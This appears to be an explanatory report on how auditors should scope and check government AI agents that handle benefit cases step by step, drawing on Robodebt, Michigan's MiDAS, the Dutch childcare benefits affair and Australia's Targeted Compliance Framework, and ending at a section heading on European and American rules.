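# Auditing government AI agents that handle citizens' cases step by step

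## What government AI agents do in a citizen's case

Casework is the part of government that deals with people one at a time. A case starts when someone claims unemployment benefit, reports a change of address, or appears in a wage database as earning more than they declared. A public body then has to identify the person, gather evidence, apply the law, tell the person the result, and pay or collect any money due. For decades officials have used software to help calculate entitlements or pick out claims to check. Some governments are now trying out AI agents, which are systems built on a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) that carry out a task over several steps using tools such as databases, forms and messages.

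A case is everything that happens in connection with one person's claim or obligation, from the first event to the last action, including any appeal. A step is one action or judgment within a case that somebody can record and check. An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of its steps in one case, including what it saw and did at each. A case usually includes more than the agent's trajectory. For example, a phone call to a member of staff or a tribunal hearing a year later belongs to the case even if the agent had no part in it. An agent system's caseload is all the cases it handles in a stated period.

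Most of the steps are not decisions in the everyday sense. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) draws on public administration research to work out what a realistic test of government agents would have to contain. It notes that public servants spend only a small fraction of their time on discretionary decisions and the rest on administration and coordination. The tasks also form processes in which one task needs the output of another. Reviews of earlier failures, including the Dutch benefits affair and Michigan's MIDAS unemployment system, often criticize a focus on the deciding step that neglects the work before and after it.

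### Rules, scores and agents

When an employer reports wages that a claimant never declared, a rule-based system recalculates the award from the new figure. A risk score moves the claim up or down a list for staff to check. An agent could look up the wage record, write to the claimant for payslips, read the reply, recalculate the award and send the decision.

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five types, separating them where a technical difference changes what officials, citizens or auditors can do. The simplest type is the hand-coded system, in which people write the rules. Examples include Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, which determine eligibility for public benefits. Anyone with the code can trace a result to a rule, and these systems typically failed because programmers had coded rules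 wrongly. A legible rule can still be unfair. For example, a rule that refuses benefits after more than six months of continuous unemployment may exclude women on maternity leave. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts by averaging people's annual income, also used only fixed rules.

A risk score comes from a model that has learned its weights from past records. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a statistical method whose weights an expert can read one by one, so Rystrøm and colleagues class it as a glass-box system. They call a system a black box when its learned logic is too complex even for experts to understand, and an auditor has to test it from outside by varying the inputs and observing the outputs. Both kinds of model usually give one output per case, and somebody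 else acts on it. Most fairness tests and impact assessments (the reviews that agencies make before launch) were developed for systems that work this way.

Language models are of the general-purpose type, which an outside company trains on broad material and an agency adapts. New York City adapted one for MyCity, a chatbot for business owners, which wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. A system of the agentic type acts over time, whereas a chatbot like MyCity stops after answering a question. In practice, developers build an agentic system by putting a language model inside a loop. The model receives the goal and the file so far and proposes an action, such as a database query. A program runs the query and adds the result to the file. The loop repeats until the agent finishes the task or passes it to a person.

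An agent chooses its steps as it works through a case, whereas a hand-coded workflow follows an order the programmer set in advance. The agent may ask one claimant for payslips and accept a database entry for the next. This is why Rystrøm and colleagues want oversight to move from judging single outputs to watching the process while it runs. An agent may also rely on other types of system, such as starting from a risk score and using a hand-coded calculator for the arithmetic, so an auditor cannot tell from the word "agent" in a contract what kind of system produced a given step.

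Being an agent is also a matter of degree. In their work on benchmarks, Rystrøm and colleagues use four dimensions from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel: autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (acting directly on the surroundings), goal complexity (breaking a large aim into smaller ones) and generality (working across different roles). An agent that only reviews benefit cases would rank low on generality but could still rank high on efficacy, because it can stop a payment.

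### What is running in late 2026

An agent can work for the citizen or for the agency, and it can advise or act. Most of the agents governments have announced so far give advice.

Private companies supply some of the agents that act for citizens. In November 2026 four British regulators, through their cooperation forum, the DRCF, told ministers what they expect of firms that sell such products (*Joint Letter on Personal AI Agents*, 2026). A day later, the digital-government specialist Loosemore knew of no published government position on how public services should respond when Meta's Muse or a rival uses them on somebody's behalf (*Latest Agentic Score*, 2026).

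It is hard to tell how much of this is happening. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 surges in demand that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI, nine of them in benefits and social protection. In almost all 84 cases, a language model wrote text and a person did the rest by hand. Agents that navigate government websites on their own were not yet evident. The method cannot show that AI caused any of the surges, and the volume figures end in 2025, so practice may have changed since then.

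Britain's assistant, GOV.UK Chat, gives advice. In two pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). It has been available in the GOV.UK app since May 2026. The UK government's launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, says the tool answers questions and links to aids such as the maternity pay calculator. Users still have to make the claim themselves. Inspired by Ukraine's Diia.AI, the Government Digital Service (2025), which builds the tool, was already exploring whether it could carry out simple transactions.

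Plans for a separate GOV.UK agent pilot go further. In *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, a UK government press release of August 2025, ministers proposed agents that would fill in forms, complete applications and book appointments. For someone moving home, the agent might update the address on a digital driving licence and register the person with a new doctor. Use would be optional, and national rollout could start in late 2027. The tender notice published two days later, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), is narrower, covering tailored guidance for major life events, beginning with entering or re-entering work. The contract has an estimated value of £0 and estimated dates of October 2025 to October 2026, with a possible extension to April 2027.

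The department chose Anthropic, which announced the project in January 2026 and calls the assistant agentic. The announcement lists career advice, help with finding training, explanations of available support, routing to the right service, and memory between visits, but gives no launch date or results. Based on that description, the pilot guides people through government services but does not change who decides what they receive.

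Estonia is moving in the same direction with Bürokratt, which began as a hand-coded chatbot. Developers are adding a language model that queries the state's databases to answer harder questions. In the long term, Bürokratt is meant to coordinate the agents of different agencies. Rystrøm and colleagues use it as their example of an agentic system, but they call it an "early vision" of one and consider such systems still in their infancy.

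Inside agencies, AI mostly prepares work for staff. The Government Digital Service reports in *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) that tools in the British probation service had summarised more than 150,000 meetings by June 2026. It also acknowledges that projects were slow to grow beyond pilots. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), researchers and practitioners at a large Canadian child welfare agency explored how AI tools might keep clients from staying involved longer than necessary. In Liverpool, government engineers will start work in January 2027, and AI is meant to help advisers notice young people who need support. The Cabinet Office promises in *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026) that trained professionals will always make the decisions.

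The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) matters most in Britain because it administers pensions and benefits to around 23 million people. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*, published in October 2026, lists the use of AI to keep child maintenance payments flowing among the department's experiments. The department is also testing a model that picks claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review. Such a model serves the same purpose as a risk score, whatever technology it uses. Staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

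PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026), which retells an article from the trade publication Route Fifty, uses Kansas's new unemployment system as its lead example of agentic AI entering everyday services. It reports that machines there now handle "auto-adjudication", in which software decides a claim without a member of staff and cases that need judgment go to people. Auto-adjudication does not require a language-model agent, since US states were already experimenting with it during the pandemic, before such agents existed.

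The purchase history suggests that the system follows fixed rules. The Kansas Department of Labor issued its tender, *Unemployment Insurance System* (2021), in April 2021, about two years before such agents began to emerge. The tender required an off-the-shelf product whose core benefits functions had already run in production for at least a year, with at least two customers. The system went live in November 2024, according to Sunflower State Radio's *Kansas Launches New Unemployment Insurance System* (2024). The Kansas Governor's Office's *Kansas Department of Labor Receives NASCIO 2025 State Information Technology Recognition Award* (2025), about a prize the system won a year later, mentioned neither AI nor agents. In September 2026, StateTech (2026) still described the department's data work as a foundation for "future AI initiatives".

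The system is more likely to be conventional software, though none of this rules out a model added after the purchase, and PYMNTS calls the platform AI-enabled. An auditor could settle the matter by asking which component issues the decision and whether a written rule accounts for each result. The stakes are high either way. FortScott.biz's *KS Unemployment Insurance System Is Modernized* carried the department's announcement that the new system was sending out 8,526 bills for overpaid benefits to people who had earlier heard of the debt through a manual process.

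None of these sources documents an AI agent that takes a benefit case from the first event to a payment or a debt without an official making any decision. Most of them concern Britain and Kansas, so they are weak evidence about other countries, and an agency may run an unannounced system. Separate systems do parts of this work, with language models summarising, advising and routing, and older software adjudicating and sending bills.

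### A seven-step example

Imagine an agency that has joined those parts together. Its agent reviews 100,000 benefit cases a month, and a full review has seven steps.

| Step | What the agent does | What it works from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read an alert | Takes in a message that a claimant's circumstances may have changed | A report from outside, such as an employer's wage return |
| 2. Match it to a person | Picks the claimant whom the alert concerns | Names, birth dates and reference numbers in the alert and the claims register |
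| 3. Obtain income evidence | Retrieves wage records | The match from step 2 and the references in the alert |
| 4. Request missing documents | Writes to the claimant for whatever the file lacks | The file after step 3 |
| 5. Apply the rules | Calculates what the claimant should receive | The file after step 4, with any reply |
| 6. Send the notice | Tells the claimant the result, the reasons and how to appeal | The result of step 5 |
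| 7. Change the payment or start debt recovery | Alters the award or opens a debt | The result of step 5 |

If every case went through all seven steps, the agent would take 700,000 steps a month. Suppose that each step was correct 99 times in 100 and that mistakes were independent. About 93% of cases (0.99 to the seventh power) would then have no mistakes, and roughly 6,800 cases a month would have at least one. Some mistakes, such as sending a letter a day late, would not affect the final result. But mistakes in this kind of work are not independent, because each step starts from what the earlier ones left in the file.

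Suppose an alert reports wages for Anna Novak. The claims register also lists an Ana Novak, who has a similar birth date and no job, and at step 2 the agent picks her instead. At step 3 it follows the payroll reference in the alert and retrieves Anna's genuine wage record. The file now contains a claimant and an income, so at step 4 nothing appears to be missing, and the agent doesn't send the letter that would have given Ana her only chance before the decision to reply that she had never worked for the employer. The calculation at step 5 is correct for the income on file. The notice goes to Ana's real address, and at step 7 the agent cuts her payment and opens a debt. If an official had to approve the debt, they would be reading the same file. A reviewer who checked the calculation against that file would find no mistake. To find it, the reviewer would have to go back to the original alert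 and to Anna's entry in the register, which the agent passed over at step 2 and had no reason to copy into the file.

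## How earlier benefits systems turned one fault into many wrong decisions

A slip in a single case put Anna Novak's wages on Ana Novak's file. A common fault, by contrast, is a defect that produces the same error in many cases because it lies in something every case passes through, such as a calculation rule, a data source or a standard letter. It harms everyone whose circumstances trigger it. Four benefits systems of the past fifteen years had at least one common fault, and none used a language model. Robodebt, Australia's scheme for recovering supposed overpayments, is the best documented of the four, because a Royal Commission (the country's highest form of public inquiry) heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government.

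### From tax record to debt collector

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, had for years compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. According to the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officers used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They read the file, contacted the person and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to supply pay details. Robodebt, which started with pilots in 2015, aimed to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, about 14 times as many for each year of data. It was meant to handle most of them online, without staff. The government expected the budget package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

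The department changed the details several times, but the sequence stayed roughly the same:

1. The department obtained a person's annual pay from the tax office and compared it with what the person had declared.
2. If the figures differed, it sent a letter asking the person to explain.
3. The person had to supply evidence, such as payslips, to show that the difference did not amount to an overpayment.
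4. If the person did not reply, could not explain the gap or simply agreed with the annual figure, the department spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of work that the employer had given.
5. Wherever this average exceeded what the person could earn in a fortnight without losing benefit, the department recorded an overpayment. It then sent a debt notice, often with a 10% penalty.
6. It took the money from current benefits, arranged repayments, called in debt collectors or seized tax refunds.

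Several of these steps had faults of their own. The 2016 online version sometimes counted the same wages twice because it failed to match different forms of an employer's name. It also sometimes deleted income that people had already declared.

The department sent the letters to whatever address it held, even for people who had left benefits years earlier. Staff had left out the compliance team's telephone number to push people online. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department had good reason to expect that most would not answer, but it went ahead with a system that used averaging when people did not reply.

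People who replied had to reconstruct earnings from as long as five years before, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some people did not want a former boss to learn that they had been on benefits. Agreeing with the letter was also risky, because someone who confirmed the annual total, which was often right, got no warning that the system would then spread it over months when they had not worked. The notices did not explain this calculation. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on such averaging, 76% of everyone who had gone through the online process.

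### The arithmetic of averaging

Australian law ties these benefits to what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose someone earns A$2,600 in each of 13 fortnights while off benefit, then loses the job and earns nothing during 13 fortnights on benefit. They correctly declare zero income for the benefit period, and their employer reports A$33,800 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,300 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden 13 × A$1,300 = A$16,900 of income while on benefit.

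The resulting debt would be smaller than the A$16,900 of income, because benefits shrink gradually as earnings rise. Suppose, as a simplified illustration, that the payment fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$300 a fortnight. The person would then appear to have been overpaid A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights and would owe A$6,500.

Averaging is harmless for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. For everyone else, the income it wrongly adds equals the number of fortnights on benefit multiplied by the difference between average fortnightly pay over the whole period and average fortnightly pay while on benefit. People mostly claim when they are earning less than usual, so this difference is usually positive. Across a large caseload, the errors therefore accumulate as debt instead of cancelling out.

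The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) shows that by 2017 the same assumption entered the process at two points. To find mismatches, the department multiplied a person's annual income by the share of the year they had spent on benefit, and compared the result with what they had declared. In the example, the result was A$33,800 × 50% = A$16,900, against a declaration of zero. The department had already averaged the income in this step, and it averaged again to measure the debt, so agreement between the two steps was no evidence that either was right.

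### One case in detail

The government and Deanna Amato agreed on that statement of facts for a test case she brought in 2019. It follows her file almost day by day. In early 2012 she began full-time study and claimed Austudy, a benefit for students aged 25 or older. She reported her fortnightly earnings from a café. She later told the Royal Commission, in evidence quoted by The Conversation, that she had worked full-time for the first half of that financial year and then stopped to study.

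In August 2017 the department received the café's figure for the year, A$24,811. It wrote to an address that Amato had left in 2014. The postal service reported the first letter as delivered. The second came back, and the department sent a third to the same address. In February 2018 an officer phoned twice, left messages, and then divided A$24,811 by 366 days and multiplied by 14 to get A$949.05 a fortnight. This produced a debt of A$2,924.28 and a penalty of A$291.10. In September the government took Amato's whole tax refund, A$1,709.87, and she found out from her accountant the following January.

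A human officer made the decision in this case after checking the file for an explanation. But under the manual, the officer could not count income that the claimant had reported earlier without verifying it in a conversation. The officer therefore could not use Amato's own fortnightly figures, although they were in the file.

When Amato complained, another officer carried out a quality check and found that the calculation began on 21 March 2012, although the department had only paid her from 4 April. Correcting the dates cut the debt by about 14%, to A$2,504.42. But the officer left the averaging in place and confirmed a debt that was almost entirely fictitious.

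Amato sued in June 2019. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, argued that the debt rested on "a predictive and speculative judgment" about income over a period that was not relevant under the law. In July the department used its legal powers to ask the café and her bank for records, and the café provided its information within a week. According to the agreed facts, the new calculation found an overpayment of A$1.48, which the department waived, and underpayments of A$486.64. The department could have requested the evidence that settled the case by letter at any time since 2017, and under the old procedure an officer might well have done so.

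### The warnings and an investigation that missed the fault

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 noted that the scheme would need new legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet said no legislation was necessary. It left out averaging and stated, falsely, that the method of assessing income would not change.

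In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, without properly evaluating the pilots. By December the press was reporting many demonstrably wrong debts, and there was a report of a young man's suicide. That month the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the minister, pointing out the averaging, the penalties imposed without proof that the person had received a letter, and the debt collection that started without warning.

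People could appeal their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where several members also found the fault. They set debts aside because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight. The department obtained other evidence in those cases, as the tribunal had directed, but kept using averages in the rest. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other claimants and their lawyers could not easily see the pattern.

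The 2017 investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examines complaints about federal agencies, is the episode that should worry an auditor most. The Ombudsman reviewed the system's business rules and reported that it raised accurate debts from the information available. That was correct only in the narrow sense that the debts followed from the annual figures. The Ombudsman decided to leave out of the report the harder question of whether an annual figure could prove a debt at all. Officials had first handed over only a favourable legal opinion and, when pressed, had explained away the 2014 advice with an account that the Royal Commission found untrue. Ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report against their critics for two years.

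In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging employers' annual figures was not permissible, and the department never asked for a final version. The government gave way only in November 2019, nearly three years after ACOSS's letter. By then the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, had reached the same view, and Amato's case was about to end in a court declaration against the government.

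In its overview, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found dishonesty and collusion to hide the lack of a legal basis, so weak checking is only part of the explanation, and even an auditor with every technical skill could have been misled. The commission also found faults that would have remained even if averaging had been lawful. For example, the department charged penalties without evidence that a person had failed to report a change in income.

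The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, many of them about ways the fault could have been found earlier. It recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, explain automated decisions in plain language, and give people a clear way to seek review. It proposed a body with the power to audit automated decisions for technical soundness, fairness and usability. It also recommended that managers respond to feedback from frontline staff, that agencies have a system for bringing significant tribunal rulings to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions on social security. Staff, it said, should generally not recover a debt while someone disputes it.

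### How many people, and how much money

Counts of the people involved range from under 400,000 to over half a million, largely because they measure different things. The commission and *Accountability and justice*, a report that had called for a royal commission, give the lower figures. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* and a Eureka Street commentary give the higher ones.

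| Figure | What it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 866,857 | Possible overpayments in the original plan, for three financial years; one person could have several | Royal Commission |
| About 433,000 people | Everyone against whom the government raised an illegitimate debt, A$1.73 billion in all | *Accountability and justice* |
| About 381,000 people | Those among them whom the government pursued for almost A$752 million | *Accountability and justice* |
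| Some 381,000 people | Those due refunds, A$746 million in all | Royal Commission |
| 526,000 people | Those asked to repay money they did not owe | Eureka Street |
| More than 500,000 people | "Victims", with no definition | Prime Minister of Australia |

The Royal Commission also mentions A$1.751 billion in cancelled debts. Adding this to the refunds could count some debts twice, because *Accountability and justice* gives a similar figure for all the illegitimate debts, including those people had already paid.

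Refunding a false debt does not compensate the person who was chased for it. A first class action settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022. The lawyers appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and the Federal Court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. About 125,000 registered claimants will share the compensation, according to SBS, which works out at A$3,800 each on average. Those who accept a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Payments to people who want an individual assessment will not begin until mid-2028, almost twelve years after the mass letters started. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above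 the savings it had hoped for.

### Michigan: from a mismatch to an accusation of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Like Robodebt, it compared claimants' information with employers' records, and in some cases it spread an employer's quarterly wage figure over individual weeks. Its distinctive failure came in the next step, when it assigned a reason for the mismatch between records.

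Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS assessed with a multiple-choice questionnaire, often sent to an online account that the person had stopped checking after leaving unemployment benefit. If claimants did not answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without anyone at the agency reviewing the case. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, plus interest, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

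The state later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made on its own between 2013 and 2015, and judged 85% of them wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong, which is a much lower error rate but still a very high one. The two groups of cases probably differed in other ways, so the comparison may overstate or understate the effect of staff involvement.

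MiDAS could correctly multiply an overpayment by four and add interest, so checking its arithmetic would not have exposed the fault. Some of the people it accused of fraud may have been overpaid, but their files contained no evidence that they had lied. A reviewer would have noticed this only by asking what evidence supported the fraud finding. The warning signs were a sharp rise in fraud findings after launch and the judges who overturned them on appeal. Claimants' lawyers were also complaining publicly before a federal lawsuit began in 2015. People who had never seen the questionnaire often missed the appeal deadline too, so the number of appeals understated the problem.

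### The Netherlands: a small defect and a whole year's repayment

The Dutch childcare benefits affair involved failures both in choosing whom to check and in deciding how much a defect in a claim should cost parents. The tax administration paid childcare benefit in advance and checked entitlement afterwards. A risk model trained on past cases helped select applications for closer inspection, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials also treated whole groups of parents as suspects because they used the same childcare agency, and stopped their payments.

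By law, parents were supposed to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, officials commonly reclaimed the entire year's benefit. Under this all-or-nothing reading of the law, a family that received €12,000 and could not document €500 of its own contribution would owe the full €12,000. Tens of thousands of parents got into serious difficulty, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

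Recalculating the €12,000 would have revealed no error, because the rule required that amount. A legal check might not have helped either, because the Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading for years, until October 2019. An auditor who relied on court defeats to reveal the problem would have waited a long time. In Robodebt, by contrast, tribunal members repeatedly said that the method was wrong, but the department ignored them. Better signals came in 2017, when the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of one large group of families, and a lawyer inside the benefits office advised that the office had acted wrongly towards them and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice.

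A review of the amounts alone would also not have shown whom officials suspected. Two families with the same missing receipt might face very different risks of having to repay everything, only because officials opened one family's file and not the other's.

### Australia again: a law that never reached the software

The Targeted Compliance Framework, which Australia introduced in 2018, penalises unemployed people who do not meet conditions such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. Failures can lead to demerit points, and enough points put a person in a "penalty zone", where their payments can be suspended, reduced and eventually cancelled, according to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*. An undeserved demerit can therefore count towards a much heavier penalty later.

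Until 2022, decision-makers had to cut or cancel payments if a job seeker persistently failed to meet requirements. Parliament then changed the law so that a human had to consider the person's circumstances first, but the computer system was never updated to match. It automatically ended the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, the news agency AAP reports. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (August 2025) lists another 45 job seekers whose payments were automatically cancelled under a different section of the law.

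A reviewer could have counted each person's failures, looked up the penalty and agreed with the system every time, because the fault was a missing step that left no wrong number to find. Some of the 964 might have lost their payments even after a proper human decision. Their cases contain a process error, meaning a step (or the lack of one) that breaks a rule or duty whether or not the final result is right. An outcome error is a final result that differs from what the law and the facts require. Nobody can say how many of these cases also had an outcome error until someone gives them the consideration the law required. The government accepts this in its plan for compensation. *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), says that the compensation process will look at what was happening in a person's life at the time, including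 whether they still needed support.

Earlier warnings had mostly been about the framework's harshness and general design. ACOSS (2025) had opposed it since 2018 and told successive ministers about the harm, and a complaint from ACOSS prompted the Ombudsman's investigation. Officials briefed the Ombudsman about possibly unlawful cancellations in November 2024, more than two and a half years after the first of them. Around the same time, the media reported system failures going back to 2018. The delay is still hard to excuse, because the department had developed the new law itself. A list matching each legal amendment to its software change would have exposed the gap in its first week.

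Many of the people harmed by the unlawful decisions had to produce detailed historical documents to get their money back, Shepparton News reports, much as Robodebt had made people prove their past earnings. By October 2026 the government had invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). That is far more than the 964 in the Ombudsman's finding. An invitation doesn't establish that a particular decision was unlawful, but the gap suggests the problems extended well beyond the one provision.

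On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed two parts of the framework: cancelling payments when people do not reconnect with services within four weeks, and suspending payments when people refuse work. The other penalties that cut or cancel payments will stay paused until the department has human decision-making safeguards in place. DEWR expects this in early 2027, according to its *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. Welfare and legal groups objected to the restart in the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026). They say that the returning rules led to more than 80,000 cancellations in a single year before the pause, and that callers routinely wait over three hours for help with an unfair penalty. These are the groups' own figures, but if they are roughly right, even a small error rate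 would affect many people.

### How far the comparison holds for AI agents

Robodebt used fixed rules, so it produced the same wrong debt every time it processed the same file. This consistency did enormous damage, but it also made the damage easier to undo. Once the government accepted that income averaging was unlawful, it could promise to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, without first working out what had gone wrong in each case.

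An AI agent can also have a single fault that affects many cases. An agency might tell it in its standing instructions that annual income is good evidence of fortnightly income, or connect it to a database that counts some employers twice. The errors would then be nearly as uniform as Robodebt's. But because an agent chooses its steps case by case, it might also average one irregular earner's pay but not another's.

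Suppose 10,000 people in a caseload have irregular earnings. A fixed averaging rule misjudges nearly all of them, and a tester who tries ten such cases will almost certainly notice. An agent that averages earnings in only one case out of ten harms far fewer people, about 1,000, but a tester who tries ten cases has a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of seeing no error. A tribunal that overturns one of these decisions may treat it as an isolated mistake, and the agency can't find the other 999 by searching for a single rule.

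In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that agents can act in ways their deployers neither intended nor could foresee. Their argument is about agents in general and supports a case for new legal infrastructure. They do not measure how often such behaviour occurs in benefits work. Unforeseeable behaviour would still differ from Robodebt's central fault, which the government's own lawyers had described before launch.

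Uneven decisions are not new to public administration. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, for example, outside employment service providers make some of the decisions about job seekers, and the department has to oversee them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second investigation, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), examined this arrangement and recommended, among other things, that the department monitor trends in the data and respond to inconsistent decisions. An agency whose AI agent made inconsistent decisions would have a similar job, probably at greater speed and volume.

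An agent that faithfully followed the Robodebt manual would probably have sent Amato the same bill. The argument that it would have done better is that a fixed rule uses only its inputs, while an agent might have noticed that her letter had come back, that she had started a course in the middle of the year, or that the café could settle the matter in a week. But the officer who raised her debt could have noticed all of this too, and under the manual, unverified earlier declarations still did not count.

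## Setting the scope: what to assess beyond the final decision

Before auditors can look for faults like these, someone has to decide which parts of the agent's work to examine. Agencies often decide this in the impact assessment they carry out before launch. If the assessment covers only the final decision, it may be nobody's job to check whether the agent picked the right Ms Novak at step 2.

Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, argues that this is a general weakness, because existing frameworks, including the EU's rules for high-risk AI, suit systems with "identifiable decision points", whereas an agent spreads a decision over many small actions. Solozobov lists six things a record needs for someone to reconstruct a decision later, and estimates that a rule-based system supplies five of them by design and an agent none. These estimates come from Solozobov's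 own framework, which grew out of work on financial fraud, and not from tests of running agents. The wording of the existing frameworks is better evidence, and it only partly supports the argument.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments have to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any system that makes or supports decisions about people's rights or interests. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the project's level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV above that. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can take 15% off its risk score. For example, a project with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III, but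 enough mitigation lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II.

That difference can determine whether a person must be involved. The questionnaire supports the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Under the directive's April 2023 text, systems at Levels I and II could make decisions alone. At Levels III and IV, a human had to make the final decision, and the process needed specific points where people could intervene.

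Adding up points can hide a serious harm. The questions about impact account for only 52 of the 169 points, so a system with the maximum impact score and no other points would be at 31%, or Level II. No real system would score like that, but most of the available points are for things other than effects on people. Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This lowers the score on risk questions, and a department that has just bought an agent probably doesn't know a lot about it yet.

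Most of the questions about harm in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) concern a single decision. Officials must answer "Are the impacts resulting from the decision reversible?" and "How long could impacts from the decision last?" They then rate, on a four-point scale, what "the decision" could do to people's rights, equality, health and economic interests. An official filling in the form for the seven-step example might think of the debt, which the agency can cancel and refund, and choose "likely reversible". That answer would be reasonable, but it would leave out the letter Ana never received at step 4 and the rent she could not pay in the meantime.

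The form also appears to predate language models. Officials must classify a model as discriminative or generative, and the form's examples of generative models are two much older statistical methods, linear discriminant analysis and naïve Bayes.

Other questions cover more than a single score. Officials have to say whether the system makes "intermediate decisions", whether it performs any operation that no human performs now, and whether each key decision point has a basis in law or policy. They must also say whether they monitor for changes in performance over time and, if they find that the system works less well for some groups, whether they have dealt with the "downstream impacts". The questions cover delay less thoroughly. A department can tick a box saying it has service standards for timeliness, which counts as mitigation, but the impact section has no question about harm from waiting.

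According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to a system that makes "one or more decisions in a series of decisions", even if an officer makes the final one. Matching records from several sources for an officer and summarising a client's file are both in scope. Opening an investigation into someone's conduct counts as a decision in its own right. A pilot is also covered if its outputs affect real clients.

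The directive does not cover systems that only automate calculations, apply a clear legal criterion such as a minimum age of 18, or check that all mandatory fields are filled in. Auditors should not copy those exclusions into their own scope, because the harm in Robodebt came from a calculation. Officials had told Cabinet that the method of assessing income was not changing, and a department that describes its own system this way might well classify it as routine arithmetic. This could happen even though income averaging had no basis in law and so arguably would never have qualified as a clear legal criterion. The directive also does not apply to some agencies, including the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays child benefit as well as collecting tax.

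After launch, departments must review the assessment on a schedule and update it when the system's functions or scope change. According to the Government of Canada, an upgrade to a system's analytical capabilities calls for a new assessment, but retraining that does not significantly change those capabilities does not. An agent's supplier might replace the underlying language model, or someone in the department might rewrite the agent's standing instructions. Either change could be trivial or could transform how the agent treats people. The scope should therefore name the person who decides whether a change is significant and the test cases that person must run before deciding.

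In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) describe the Canadian assessment as primarily a tool for use before launch. They studied the federal AI register, a public list of 409 systems, and found that its entries focus on technical details and include little about the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that staff need to run the systems. An auditor who set the scope from such entries alone would miss much of the process around the software.

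### The European and American rules

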